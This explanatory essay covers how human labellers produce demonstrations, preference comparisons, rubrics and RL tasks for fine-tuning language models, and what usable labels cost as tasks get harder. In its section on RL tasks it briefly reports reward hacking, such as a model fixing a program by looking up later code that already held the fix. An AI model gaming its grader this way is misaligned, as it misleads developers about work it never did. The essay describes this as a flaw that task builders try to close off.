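# Human data labelling for fine-tuning language models, and its cost as tasks get harder

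## What data labellers make and how it trains a model

Human data labelling for fine-tuning is paid work in which people teach a language model how to answer. Before this, the model's developer trains it on a very large body of writing until it predicts the next word well. The resulting model contains a lot of information but is a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, shows how one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to produce text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

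Developers call that further training fine-tuning, or post-training. Much of the material for it comes from labellers, whom companies pay to write example answers, compare answers, write grading criteria and build practice tasks. Generalist labellers need no special credentials, while experts, such as physicians or mathematicians, have professional or academic training in their field. A company called a vendor usually recruits and manages the labellers and sells their output to the AI developer.

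Suppose the manager of a chain of shops uploads a workbook of last year's sales and types, "Show me revenue by region and tell me which region needs attention." Labellers can make four different products from this invented prompt.

### Demonstrations

To write a demonstration, a labeller reads the prompt and writes from scratch the answer a good assistant would give. In this example, that is a small table, a sentence naming the weakest region, and perhaps one thing to look into. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on thousands of such prompts and answers, with the same objective as before, predicting the next word. Each step adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the labeller's words more probable after that prompt.

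A well-documented early case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built before ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report about 13,000 training prompts, most written by the labellers themselves, with demonstrations (example answers). The answers were short, averaging 38 tokens (words or pieces of words) on the labellers' own prompts and 88 on customers' prompts. To choose labellers, the researchers had scored each candidate's trial demonstrations from 1 to 7 and looked for an average of about 6.

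Demonstrations have since become longer and more unusual. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 labellers for a report that appears in Chinese on 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Some write "golden outputs", ideal answers to professional tasks. Others also write out every step that led them to the answer, in the voice of a chatbot reasoning through the task, so that the model can imitate the reasoning as well as the result.

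### Preference comparisons

Lambert notes that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, so in comparison labelling the model writes the answers and the labeller judges them. For InstructGPT, labellers first rated each answer on its own from 1 to 7 and marked yes or no for each fault on a list, such as failing to follow the instruction or giving harmful advice. They then ranked all the answers to that prompt, between four and nine of them, with ties allowed. Without ties, ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine yields 36.

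Labellers followed written instructions on what to value. Under the instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations, a helpful answer addressed the question the user meant to ask, even if it was badly worded, and a truthful summary added nothing that was not in the source. The researchers told labellers to put helpfulness first when they made training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished model. The same two answers could therefore have been ranked in opposite orders at different stages of the project. A preference label records a person's judgement under a particular set of instructions. The preferred answer may still be incorrect, because it only has to be judged better than the others shown.

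The comparisons then train a reward model, which is a language model that its developers have altered to output a single score for an answer. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, links scores to choices like this:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) - r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Suppose answer A gives the manager a correct table and names the weakest region, and answer B gives the table and a paragraph of generalities. If the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, then r(B) - r(A) is -1.5, exp(-1.5) is about 0.22, and the formula gives 1/1.22, or about 0.82. The reward model predicts that a labeller would pick A about 82 times in 100. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same result, and equal scores give one half.

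Training compares that prediction with the labeller's actual choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice, or about 0.20 if the labeller picked A and about 1.70 if the labeller picked B. An unexpected choice therefore changes the scores much more than an expected one. Some early projects had labellers rate on an eight-point scale how much better one answer was, but the reward model still learned only from which answer they preferred.

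Once trained, the reward model scores answers in place of the labellers. InstructGPT's last stage used about 31,000 customer prompts and no human labels. The model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score when the model strayed far from the version that had learned from demonstrations. The reward model only approximates what people prefer, so a model trained solely to maximise its score will learn to give answers that it rates too highly.

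### Rubrics

A single score does not show what was good about an answer. A rubric does: it is a written list of criteria, often with weights, against which someone or something grades the answer. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) likens writing one to designing a bar exam. The labeller sees the prompt, and perhaps some of the model's attempts, and types criteria. For the sales prompt these might be:

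- names the region with the lowest revenue (+8)
- gives revenue figures that match the workbook (+5)
- suggests a next step that follows from the data (+3)
- invents a cause that the workbook does not support (-6)

HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians, follows this pattern. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), each criterion carries between -10 and 10 points, and the grader decides whether the answer meets each one. The score is the total points for the criteria met, divided by the most an answer could earn. Under this scoring, an answer to the manager that names the right region and gives the right figures but invents a cause scores (8 + 5 - 6)/16, or about 0.44.

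The grader is commonly another language model, so a good rubric turns the labeller's expertise into small checks that a cheaper grader can carry out. A criterion such as "shows sound commercial judgement" doesn't do this, because whoever applies it has to supply all the expertise. Lambert reprints an instruction for drafting science rubrics that requires criteria a non-expert could apply without looking anything up. Vendors have the rubrics checked too, and some of the people Dzieza interviewed spend their time grading other people's rubrics.

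*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used checklists of this kind as the training signal in medicine and science, and this worked better than asking a model for one overall mark. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward as the sum of each criterion's weight times its score.

In a small experiment, *Autorubric* (2026) used rubrics to train a model with 4 billion weights. The prompts came from a set of 402, each with about seven expert-curated yes-or-no criteria. On 81 prompts kept out of training, the number of perfect answers rose from 21 to 30. The largest gains were in style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and fact stayed unmet, and the average training score began to fall after the third pass through the data. Running the grading model cost about $12 in total, so applying a rubric is cheap, and the expense is in getting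 a good one. Models can also draft rubrics, but *Rubricon* (2026), which trained a model on machine-written rubrics, still judged the result against expert-written ones.

### RL tasks and environments

So far the manager's assistant has only produced text. In a reinforcement learning (RL) task, it has to open the workbook and do the job. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this business for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, define a task as a prompt and a grader. The environment is the set of actions the model can take and the surroundings that determine what those actions do, such as files, tools or a copy of an application.

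One of their examples closely matches the manager's request. In an imitation of Excel, the model has to build a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader compares its table with a reference solution. The labeller who writes such a task sees the raw workbook, types the prompt, builds the correct table and specifies what counts as a match. This comparison can grade only half of the manager's prompt. The other half, "which region needs attention", has no reference table, so it would need a rubric.

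Training against a grader goes roughly as follows.

1. The training software opens a fresh copy of the workbook and gives the model the prompt.
2. The model makes many separate attempts, say 64, each a chain of actions such as selecting cells, entering a formula and reading the result.
3. The grader scores every attempt, for instance 1 for a matching table and 0 for anything else.
4. The algorithm compares each score with the average for that task. If 16 of the 64 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so a success stands 0.75 above it and a failure 0.25 below.
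5. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that the actions in the better attempts become more probable and those in the worse attempts less so, and training moves on to another task.

The model learns to build the table from its own successful attempts, without a human demonstration, so the task's difficulty has to be chosen carefully. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, all the scores equal the average and the model learns nothing. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A rate of zero may also mean that the task is impossible, so a second labeller may have to solve it without seeing the answer to show that it can be done.

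The other check is for reward hacking, where the model earns the score without doing the work. For example, a model asked to repair a program has been able to look up later versions of the code, which contained the repair. Interviewees said that robustness against reward hacking is the most important mark of a task's quality, and one said that achieving it takes many rounds of revision. They estimated that most tasks sell for $200 to $2,000.

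Environments come from several kinds of labour. ChinaTalk, a newsletter, describes vendors that build a copy of PowerPoint and hire consultants and designers to write the rubric for a good slide deck. For coding, vendors buy companies' code archives, which contain real bugs and the engineers' fixes. Dzieza's interviewees worked in teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants that acted out a project at an imaginary firm, such as a mining company deciding whether to enter the data centre business. The teams got their own email accounts and calendars, and continued until they had produced at least a hundred documents. Another team then used the documents to write tasks that a model working in that firm would fail.

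### From developer to labeller

Lambert describes how a developer buys preference data. The developer finds a vendor, signs a contract, and agrees on a long document of instructions and corner cases. The developer has to book work in high demand, such as mathematics and coding, weeks ahead. The data then arrives in weekly batches, over about six weeks for a smaller contract. The developer trains on the early batches, discards much of that data, and corrects the instructions. The developer has to work quickly because comparisons are most useful for training when the answers come from the current model or a close relative, so a batch becomes less useful if it isn't used promptly.

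The vendor recruits the labellers. Katya, a marketing writer given a pseudonym in Dzieza's report, answered an advertisement for copywriting that paid $45 an hour and up. An AI interviewer named Melvin then asked her about her CV in a video interview. The vendor, Mercor, offered her a job that came with a contract, a background check and monitoring software for her computer. She joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were writing prompts, ideal answers and lists of criteria. Each task took several hours.

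Some employers test labellers before hiring them. OpenAI hired about 40 for InstructGPT through Upwork and the vendor Scale AI, and chose them using a four-part screening. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers, wrote replies to delicate prompts, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognise offensive speech. The researchers looked for about 75 per cent agreement with their own judgements on the flagging and ranking. The buyer also decides how many labellers see each item, what they can be dismissed for, and whether to average out their disagreements or keep them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) observes that developers' technical reports often do not explain these choices.

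Reviewers then check the work, and payment can depend on their review. Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes a platform for mathematicians where peers must approve every prompt and its answer. The platform advertises $50 an hour but pays $25 for reviewing, which makes up half the tasks, and pays nothing for a question the model gets right quickly. Longreads (2026) excerpts a screenwriter's account of typing rubrics into an online table and queuing on a 24-hour Zoom call to discuss a task with a reviewer.

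InstructGPT's labellers could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Katya's managers spoke only of "the client", and she never learned whose model she was training or why. When the instructions don't cover a case, a labeller in her position can ask a reviewer, but the reviewer may not know any more than she does.

### Four meanings of "harder"

People in this trade say that the work is getting harder, and they can mean quite different things.

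One is that an answer or a task takes longer to write. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* cites a linguist who wrote questions to defeat OpenAI's models. He said he managed three or four a week against o3, but only one or two against GPT-5, its 2025 successor. This is one man's estimate, but it isolates the effect because his skill was the same as before and each usable question took him about twice as long.

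The writing may instead require a rarer skill. Many people can total sales by region, but a treatment plan needs a physician. The physician may finish it in ten minutes, while a generalist would get it wrong even with a month to work on it.

A task can also be hard because of the checking, which may take longer than the writing or need someone with rarer skills. A program can quickly check whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy. Dzieza attributes the demand for professional rubric-writers to this lack.

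Finally, competent people may disagree. InstructGPT's labellers, who were screened and instructed, agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues cite an earlier project on summaries in which the researchers agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. Some of this apparent disagreement may be noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often answer without holding a settled view. In its data, dropping the most inconsistent labellers reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Cleaning the data can remove that kind of noise, but two good editors may still hold different opinions, and hiring ten more would only measure the split more precisely.

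These four can vary independently. A proof may take a mathematician months to find and a colleague an afternoon to check. A sales forecast takes an afternoon to write, but it may be a year before anyone knows if it was right. An advertising slogan is quick to write and read, but people may never agree on whether it is good.

Labellers who compare answers don't have to write them. Comparison works as long as good answers remain easier to recognise than to produce. With a rubric or an automatic grader, an expert specifies the check once, in advance, and a machine can then repeat it thousands of times. Neither tool resolves disagreements between experts. The rubric contains the view of its author or the client, and the grader applies that view consistently.

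## Why a usable label costs more as the task gets harder

Whoever buys labels also pays for work that never reaches the model. Reviewers spend time on every item, and some items fail. The cost of a usable label, one that survives the checks and goes into training, is roughly:

Cost per usable item = (author's wage × author's hours + number of reviewers × reviewer's wage × review hours + overhead) / share accepted

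Overhead is the costs that don't depend on how long an item takes, such as recruitment, management and software. Dividing by the share of items accepted spreads the cost of rejected items over the accepted ones. If reviewers accept half the items, the cost of each usable item includes the cost of one rejected item.

The two examples below use invented figures and exclude overhead. In the chat comparison, a generalist picks the better of two answers and nobody reviews the choice. In the expert task, a specialist writes a problem and its solution, and two colleagues on the same wage check both.

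| | Chat comparison | Expert task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | $20 | $110 | 5.5 |
| Author's time | 5 minutes | 6 hours | 72 |
| Author's pay | $1.67 | $660 | 396 |
| Review | none | 2 × 1.5 hours = $330 | – |
| Share accepted | 90% | 60% | – |
| Cost per usable item | $1.85 | $1,650 | about 890 |

Most of the difference in cost comes from how long the task takes. Five minutes of the specialist's time, at 90 per cent acceptance and without review, would cost about $10. The six-hour task would still cost $300 if everyone involved earned only $20 an hour. Review and the lower acceptance rate each multiply the cost by 1.5.

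When an item takes this long, though, a drop in the acceptance rate is expensive. A fall from 60 to 40 per cent adds $825 to the cost of the expert task, the same as 7.5 more hours of the author's time.

The formula assumes that the buyer pays for rejected work in full and starts again. If the author can instead repair a rejected task in two hours, and it then passes one more review, the average cost drops to $1,144. If the vendor instead refuses to pay authors for rejected tasks, its cost is $1,210, but the author works ten hours for every six paid, so the author's effective pay falls from $110 an hour to $66. This shifts part of the labour cost to the author without reducing the total.

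Overhead can add a lot to the cost of tasks set in a simulated application. Barber and Denain cite about $20,000 for a copy of a website. Spread over 200 tasks, that adds $100 to the cost of each, before dividing by the share of tasks accepted.

### A measured case

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) records how the price of a label changed when much of the work turned out to be poor. Annotators read Reddit comments and decided whether "they" meant several people, an unspecified person (as in "any expert worth their salt") or one specific person. Each annotator labelled 48 comments in about an hour. Crowdworkers on Prolific, a recruitment site for online studies, earned £15 an hour, and seven local students with good results in linguistics got a flat 30 Swiss francs.

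Hartmann discarded the labels from 23 of the 41 crowdworkers who had said they were skilled in English. All 41 had been paid, so each remaining label cost about 2.3 times as much as it would have if every label had been kept.

| Cost in US dollars | Crowdworkers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Per 100 labels | 40.98 | 68.75 |
| Per 100 correct labels | 59.82 | 85.13 |
| Per 100 usable labels | 93.33 | 68.75 |

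Although the crowd is cheaper per correct label, the students are cheaper per usable one. The price per correct label is of little use for training unless the buyer can tell which labels are correct, because otherwise the wrong ones go into the training data too. Only 68.5 per cent of the crowd's labels were correct, against 80.8 per cent of the students'.

But the comparison per usable label is slightly unfair to the crowd, because the student price counts all seven students as usable without applying Hartmann's filter. That filter removed people who scored below chance on a set of attention checks, then kept the more accurate half of the rest, which left 18 crowdworkers and only two students. Applying it to the student price would raise that price to about $241. With so few students, the difference in accuracy between the groups also wasn't statistically significant. The narrower finding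 still holds that discarding more than half of a workforce more than doubled the price of what was left.

Crowdworkers who said they had skills in English language were no more accurate than those who didn't, who were right 69.0 per cent of the time. Hartmann could identify the good annotators only because he already had the right answers to compare theirs with. For a buyer without an answer key, the obvious alternative is to ask several people and take the majority view.

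### Why more votes do not replace skill

Suppose n people, with n odd, each choose between two answers, each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The majority is right with probability

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n people are right. If each person is right 75 per cent of the time, nine votes are enough for a majority that is right 95 per cent of the time. At 60 per cent it takes 67 votes (65 fall just short, at 94.9 per cent), and at 55 per cent it takes 269. Halving a rater's margin over a coin toss roughly quadruples the number of votes.

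Collecting many votes gets expensive when each one takes a long time. If judging an answer takes an hour and a half, each vote from a generalist paid $20 an hour costs $30, so nine votes cost $270 and 67 cost $2,010. One vote from a specialist who is paid $110 an hour and is right 95 per cent of the time costs $165.

Majority voting lowers accuracy when each labeller is right less than 50 per cent of the time. If each is right 45 per cent of the time, the majority of nine labellers is right about 38 per cent of the time, and the majority of 101 about 16 per cent. Individual accuracy can easily fall below 50 per cent on a hard question with an attractive wrong answer, because people who lack the relevant training tend to choose it.

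All these figures assume independent errors, which is optimistic. When errors are correlated, n votes carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between two voters. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured this in ten language models acting as judges. Their average correlation was only 0.206, yet the ten were equivalent to just 3.51 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. At that correlation, no number of judges would be equivalent to more than about five independent ones.

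*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar loss. Its test checks for shared mistakes beyond those expected because some items are harder for everyone.

Those judges were models, and people may share fewer errors, or different ones. Hartmann's annotators give some idea of how much people's errors overlap. About a dozen people saw each comment, and on average they were right about 70 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right a little over 90 per cent of the time, by a rough calculation. It was actually right 86.2 per cent of the time.

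Some of the shared mistakes came from the instructions, which said that "everyone" and "no one" count as plural. Many annotators applied the more general rule that a statement about all members of a group is generic. A thousand more annotators with the same instructions would presumably have made the same mistake. Hartmann took the disagreement as a reason to revise his categories.

The best student scored 95.7 per cent, well above the majority, and the best language model, Kimi K3, scored 94.5 per cent. Some of the student's lead will be luck, since this was the best score among 73 people, but the result fits the arithmetic. A buyer who can find one person who understands the question can get better labels from that person than from a crowd that doesn't understand it.

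### Monitoring work without the answers

A vendor can't see how carefully a labeller works. On simple tasks, it can check by mixing in golden questions, which are hidden test items whose answers it already knows. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) treats this arrangement as a contract. The company pays a base wage, scores the labeller on n hidden questions, and adds a bonus if the score reaches a pass mark. The labeller knows this rule when deciding how much effort to put in.

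Extra test questions reduce doubt about who has earned the bonus only slowly, because labellers adjust their effort to the test. A longer test measures effort more precisely, so a labeller can safely ease off until they are only just above the pass mark, where the outcome is uncertain again. In the model, the variance of the pass-or-fail result therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of questions, whereas doubt would shrink exponentially if effort were fixed. Going from 25 questions to 100 cuts the variance by a factor of about 2.4.

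Liu and colleagues conclude from the theory that a golden question must have a certain answer and look like the ordinary work. They tested this on 90 annotators recruited through Prolific. Some got genuine comparisons with a clear answer, and others got items with an instruction such as "Please select the first option". The genuine comparisons were better at separating careful annotators from careless ones. This is useful evidence for routine comparisons, where inattention is the main worry.

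Both requirements are difficult to meet for hard tasks. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of golden questions, up to about a hundred. Thirty of the five-minute comparisons above take 2.5 hours and cost $50 in wages. Thirty of the six-hour expert tasks take 180 hours and cost $19,800 for each author tested, and they produce nothing new because the buyer already has the answers. The buyer also has to start with thirty such tasks whose answers are certain, which it can't get cheaply, or it wouldn't need the expert.

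The way the questions are chosen is also a problem. Liu and colleagues propose picking the comparisons on which a reward model is most confident. On most of the six datasets they checked, the model's choice matched the human label more than 90 per cent of the time for the most confident tenth of comparisons. These are likely to be the easy ones, so a labeller could get them all right without being able to judge the rest, or by pasting everything into a chatbot.

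Other methods try to work without a known answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, argue that checking preference labels against an expert's choices works poorly because competent people have different preferences. They propose testing whether a labeller's judgements are consistent with one another. This catches random clicking, but not a labeller who makes the same mistake every time.

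Peer prediction rewards labellers according to how well their answers help predict other people's answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proves that answering honestly is approximately the best strategy under such a scheme when the pool is large and labellers' prior beliefs come from the same distribution. A vendor may have thousands of generalists to form such a pool, but it won't have that many specialists in one branch of surgery.

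Agreement also means less if the labellers all consult the same chatbot. One researcher told Barber and Denain that it was hard to know whether contractors were "just using LLMs", and that motivating them and checking their work was the grunt work of the business. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) adapts peer prediction to this problem. It uses a measure of what the labellers' answers have in common after allowing for information from the chatbot. Any agreement that remains is better evidence that people did the work.

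For a difficult task with no answer key, the most convincing check may be to have a second expert solve it blind. In the illustration, this adds another six hours and $660 before dividing by the share of tasks accepted, which raises the cost of a usable task from $1,650 to $2,750 and makes checking more expensive than writing.

### How much a task is worth to the buyer

A developer also has to decide how much to spend on a task, and one influential answer starts from the computing power that training will use. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, August 2025) makes this case. It was written for Mechanize, a company that builds and sells RL tasks and so has an interest in the conclusion.

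They began with the price of running Grok 4, then a leading model, at $15 per million tokens of output. An attempt at a frontier task already ran to about 100,000 tokens, in their experience, and lengths were growing about fivefold a year, so they assumed 500,000 a year later. For the number of attempts per task they took 64, as in the training of the model DeepSeek-R1:

500,000 tokens × $15 per million × 64 attempts = $480 per task per training run

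Developers reuse tasks in later runs, and five uses bring the total to $2,400. With the shorter attempts of 2025, the same calculation gives $480 over five uses. That is close to the threshold of about $500 below which developers already thought buying was inefficient.

Erdil and colleagues regard data and compute as complements, meaning each is worth more when the other is plentiful. A developer about to spend $2,400 running a task would be foolish to save money by using a $100 task that teaches the model little. They predicted that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task and move away from tasks generated by software or written by large numbers of low-paid contractors.

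It seems right that spending on tasks should rise with spending on compute, but that doesn't determine how high it should be. In a simple model, a task costs K in compute and d to make, and the useful training signal grows as dᵃ, with a between 0 and 1. The developer gets the most signal per dollar at d = aK/(1 − a). If a is 0.5, doubling the spending on a task gives 41 per cent more signal, and the developer should match the $2,400 of compute with $2,400 on the task. If a is 0.1, doubling gives only 7 per cent more, and the right amount is $267. Spending rises in proportion to compute in both cases, but the proportion depends on the returns to quality, which the Mechanize essay does not measure.

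ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, says as much: it is unclear what the returns to quality are. The essay appeared on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site. It put the compute for a hard software task at $10 to $1,000, from 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to a dollar each, and agreed that this could justify spending a similar order of magnitude on the task itself.

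When a commenter on the forum pointed to Mechanize's higher figures, ryan_greenblatt agreed with the direction but replied that they overstated spending on the average environment a year ahead by "maybe 10x or more". He said that developers also train on many smaller tasks with shorter attempts, and that the public price of a model's output can easily be three times what the computing costs its developer. He also expected spending on environments to be about a tenth of spending on RL compute, because a company can buy more chips from an established industry but can't quickly find many more people who build good tasks. The last two reasons alone would reduce $2,400 to $80. He found it more plausible that some high-quality environments would cost what Mechanize predicted.

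A reader commenting on the Redwood Research blog argued instead that $10 to $1,000 was too low by a factor of ten or a hundred, since a run might have 100 steps with about 100 attempts in each. That gives 10,000 attempts, but they would all count towards one task only if every step used the same task.

The prices that Barber and Denain heard in early 2026, mostly $200 to $2,000 a task, lie between the two positions. Most were still below "a few thousand", but only about half of the year that Mechanize had allowed had passed.

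### Is checking the scarce part?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, take the difficulty of checking much further. They argue that as machines make it cheap to produce work, the limit on the economy becomes the human capacity to verify it. In their model the cost of verifying a task is

cost to verify = w(S) × t / S

Here S is the checker's experience, w(S) is the wage for that level of experience, and t is the time until the true result is known. For a programming error t may be milliseconds, while for an investment it may be years. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can foresee a result without waiting for it, but experts also charge more. If a checker with twice the experience needs half the time and earns less than twice as much, checking gets cheaper. If the wage triples, checking costs 50% more. The paper calls this "verification cost disease".

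They add two reasons why expert checkers might become scarcer. Junior staff learn judgement by doing routine work, which machines are taking over. Senior staff turn their knowledge into training data, for example by writing rubrics, and that data helps to replace them. They think using models as checkers doesn't solve the problem, because the models share blind spots.

This argument is theoretical and does not estimate how fast wages rise with experience or how long feedback takes in different jobs. Treating t as a direct multiplier is also a strong assumption. The stated justification is that the checker remains liable until the truth comes out, but a labeller who approves a sales forecast is paid and has no liability for the next year's sales. In labelling, a long wait more likely means that nobody can establish the right answer in time to use it.

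Verification is scarce partly by definition. Catalini and colleagues count a check as execution once a machine can run it as a test, and they use "verification" only for the checks that nobody has managed to automate.

The opposing case is about how much can be automated. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on the machine-learning researcher Jason Wei's website, starts from the observation that many solutions are much easier to check than to find, with sudoku as the standard example. The essay also includes cases where the two take about as long, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, and cases where checking takes longer. For example, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

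Preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests in advance can greatly reduce the cost of labels. Suppose an expert spends four hours at $110 an hour writing tests for one task, for a total of $440. With Mechanize's figures of 64 attempts per use and five uses, the tests would grade 320 attempts at about $1.38 each. If the expert instead spent an hour and a half reading each attempt, the total would be $52,800.

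An automatic check is so much cheaper than expert review that a developer will use one wherever it works. Making the check robust against reward hacking still requires paying for expert review, but only once per task.

The essay then proposes a "verifier's law", under which the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train a model to do it. Its main evidence is that models have solved most of the popular benchmarks, which are easy to verify. But as the essay notes, a benchmark that was hard to verify would be unlikely to become popular, so this evidence is weaker than it sounds. If the law is even roughly right, models will improve fastest on tasks that are cheap to check, and developers will need fewer people for those tasks. More of the work they still buy from people will be slow or expensive to check, so the average usable label would cost more even if no individual task became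 harder.

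## What developers' papers record about their labellers

Using the cost formula requires knowing who did the labelling, how long each item took, what the work paid and how much of the labelled data the buyer kept. Between 2017 and 2023, several AI developers published some of this information about their own projects. The people who ran the labelling also chose what to report, so their papers are weak evidence that a procedure worked well, but better evidence about quantities and about problems the researchers had no reason to invent.

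### From video clips to summaries

In an early project, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and programs that play Atari video games on people's choices between two clips, each one or two seconds long. The contractors read a task description of only one or two sentences and took three to five seconds over an average choice. In the best-known result, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour, which shows how little feedback the method needs. The researchers made those comparisons themselves, so the result is not evidence about hired labellers.

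According to a footnote, about 5,000 labels for the Atari games took five hours, which came to $36 at the US minimum wage, or 0.7 cents a label. The computing cost about $25.

Even these labels varied in quality. On most of the games, training on the contractors' choices often worked only about as well as training on 40 per cent fewer choices from a program that knew the true score. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the contractors made mistakes, applied different standards and worked at an uneven pace. In the game Q*bert, the program trained on human choices never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. For one walking robot, training on human choices worked better than training on the scoring program's, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

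For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), freelancers working through Scale AI picked the best of four story continuations or four summaries. About 5,000 labels were enough to change the style of the stories, and 20,000 did no better. Training the summarisation model took up to 60,000 labels, and it mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labellers nonetheless preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written ones 96 per cent of the time.

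The researchers concluded that the labellers were not judging the quality the researchers had in mind. A copied sentence is usually accurate, and a labeller who mainly checks for copying can work quickly. The labels therefore recorded a quicker judgement than the one the researchers thought they were paying for. The researchers also noted that their label counts left out quality-control questions and the work of labellers they had dropped. In a short project, this unused labelling can easily exceed the labelling used for training.

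Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to fix this by supervising labellers much more closely. The researchers compared many summaries themselves before writing any instructions. They then recruited labellers through Upwork, Scale and the labelling service Lionbridge. During paid training, labellers saw the researchers' choice and reasons immediately after some comparisons. The researchers dropped those who were too slow or disagreed with them too often. Before each comparison, labellers read the summaries without the original post and wrote down what they thought the summaries meant, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The researchers also held office hours and video calls, and drew 10 to 20 per cent of each labeller's questions from a shared pool so that they could compare labellers.

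Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons, which took "thousands of labeler hours". If that means at least 2,000 hours, each comparison took nearly two minutes on average, about thirty times as long as a choice between video clips. Because of the expense, they could not also collect an equally large set of good demonstrations to test against the comparisons.

Between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, each doubling of the data made the reward model about 1.1 percentage points more accurate. If that trend continued, the next gain of that size would have required about as many new comparisons as had already been collected.

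Stiennon and colleagues also tested whether better labels were worth paying for. On comparisons that several people had judged, taking the most common answer of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. This is close to the 78 per cent expected if the labellers were as accurate as the researchers and made independent errors. But three labels cost three times as much as one, so the researchers usually collected only one per comparison in order to cover more comparisons. Excluding the labellers who agreed least with the others brought no improvement, and including low-confidence labels worked better than omitting them. This differs from Hartmann's case, where more than half the crowd's work was unusable, but Stiennon and colleagues had already trained their labellers and dismissed the weakest.

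### Labelling whatever users ask

InstructGPT extended the work from summaries to almost anything that OpenAI's customers typed. Ouyang and colleagues list the training sets by the origin of the prompts:

| Training set | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning, no human labels | 0 | 31,144 |

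These counts are a poor guide to the hours worked. Some labellers wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers turned it into multiple training items by drawing different sets of examples, so people wrote fewer than 11,295 instructions. The count of rankings understates the work involved, because a labeller could have to give nine answers a rating and eleven yes-or-no marks each before ranking them.

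The screening test did not visibly make these labellers more consistent. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same vendors without the test and kept its work out of the training data. Members of that group agreed with each other 77.3 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent for the screened group. The test may still have found people who were better at spotting sensitive content, but it partly scored agreement with the researchers, so one would have expected at least some gain in consistency.

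The work required no special credentials, but 17 of the 19 labellers who answered a voluntary survey had at least an undergraduate degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 per cent each, followed by American at 17 per cent. In a similar survey of 21 labellers from the summary project, most were also graduates, and Americans were the largest national group.

Anthropic supervised its labellers much less closely for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). It invited US workers with a "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to chat with a model and choose the better of two replies at each turn. About 20 of them produced roughly 80 per cent of the data at that stage. The researchers chose whom to keep by reading their conversations rather than by measuring the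 accuracy of their labels, on the theory that people who write well and ask interesting questions also judge answers well.

Anthropic also hired people on Upwork, where it is easier to pay by the hour, which encourages careful work. But the Mechanical Turk workers were much faster and supplied about 80 per cent of the final data. When they reported that a new version of the system was slow to respond, Anthropic raised their pay to compensate. Altogether the workers made about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 in conversations where they tried to provoke harmful replies. At about four comparisons per conversation, that is roughly 40,000 conversations.

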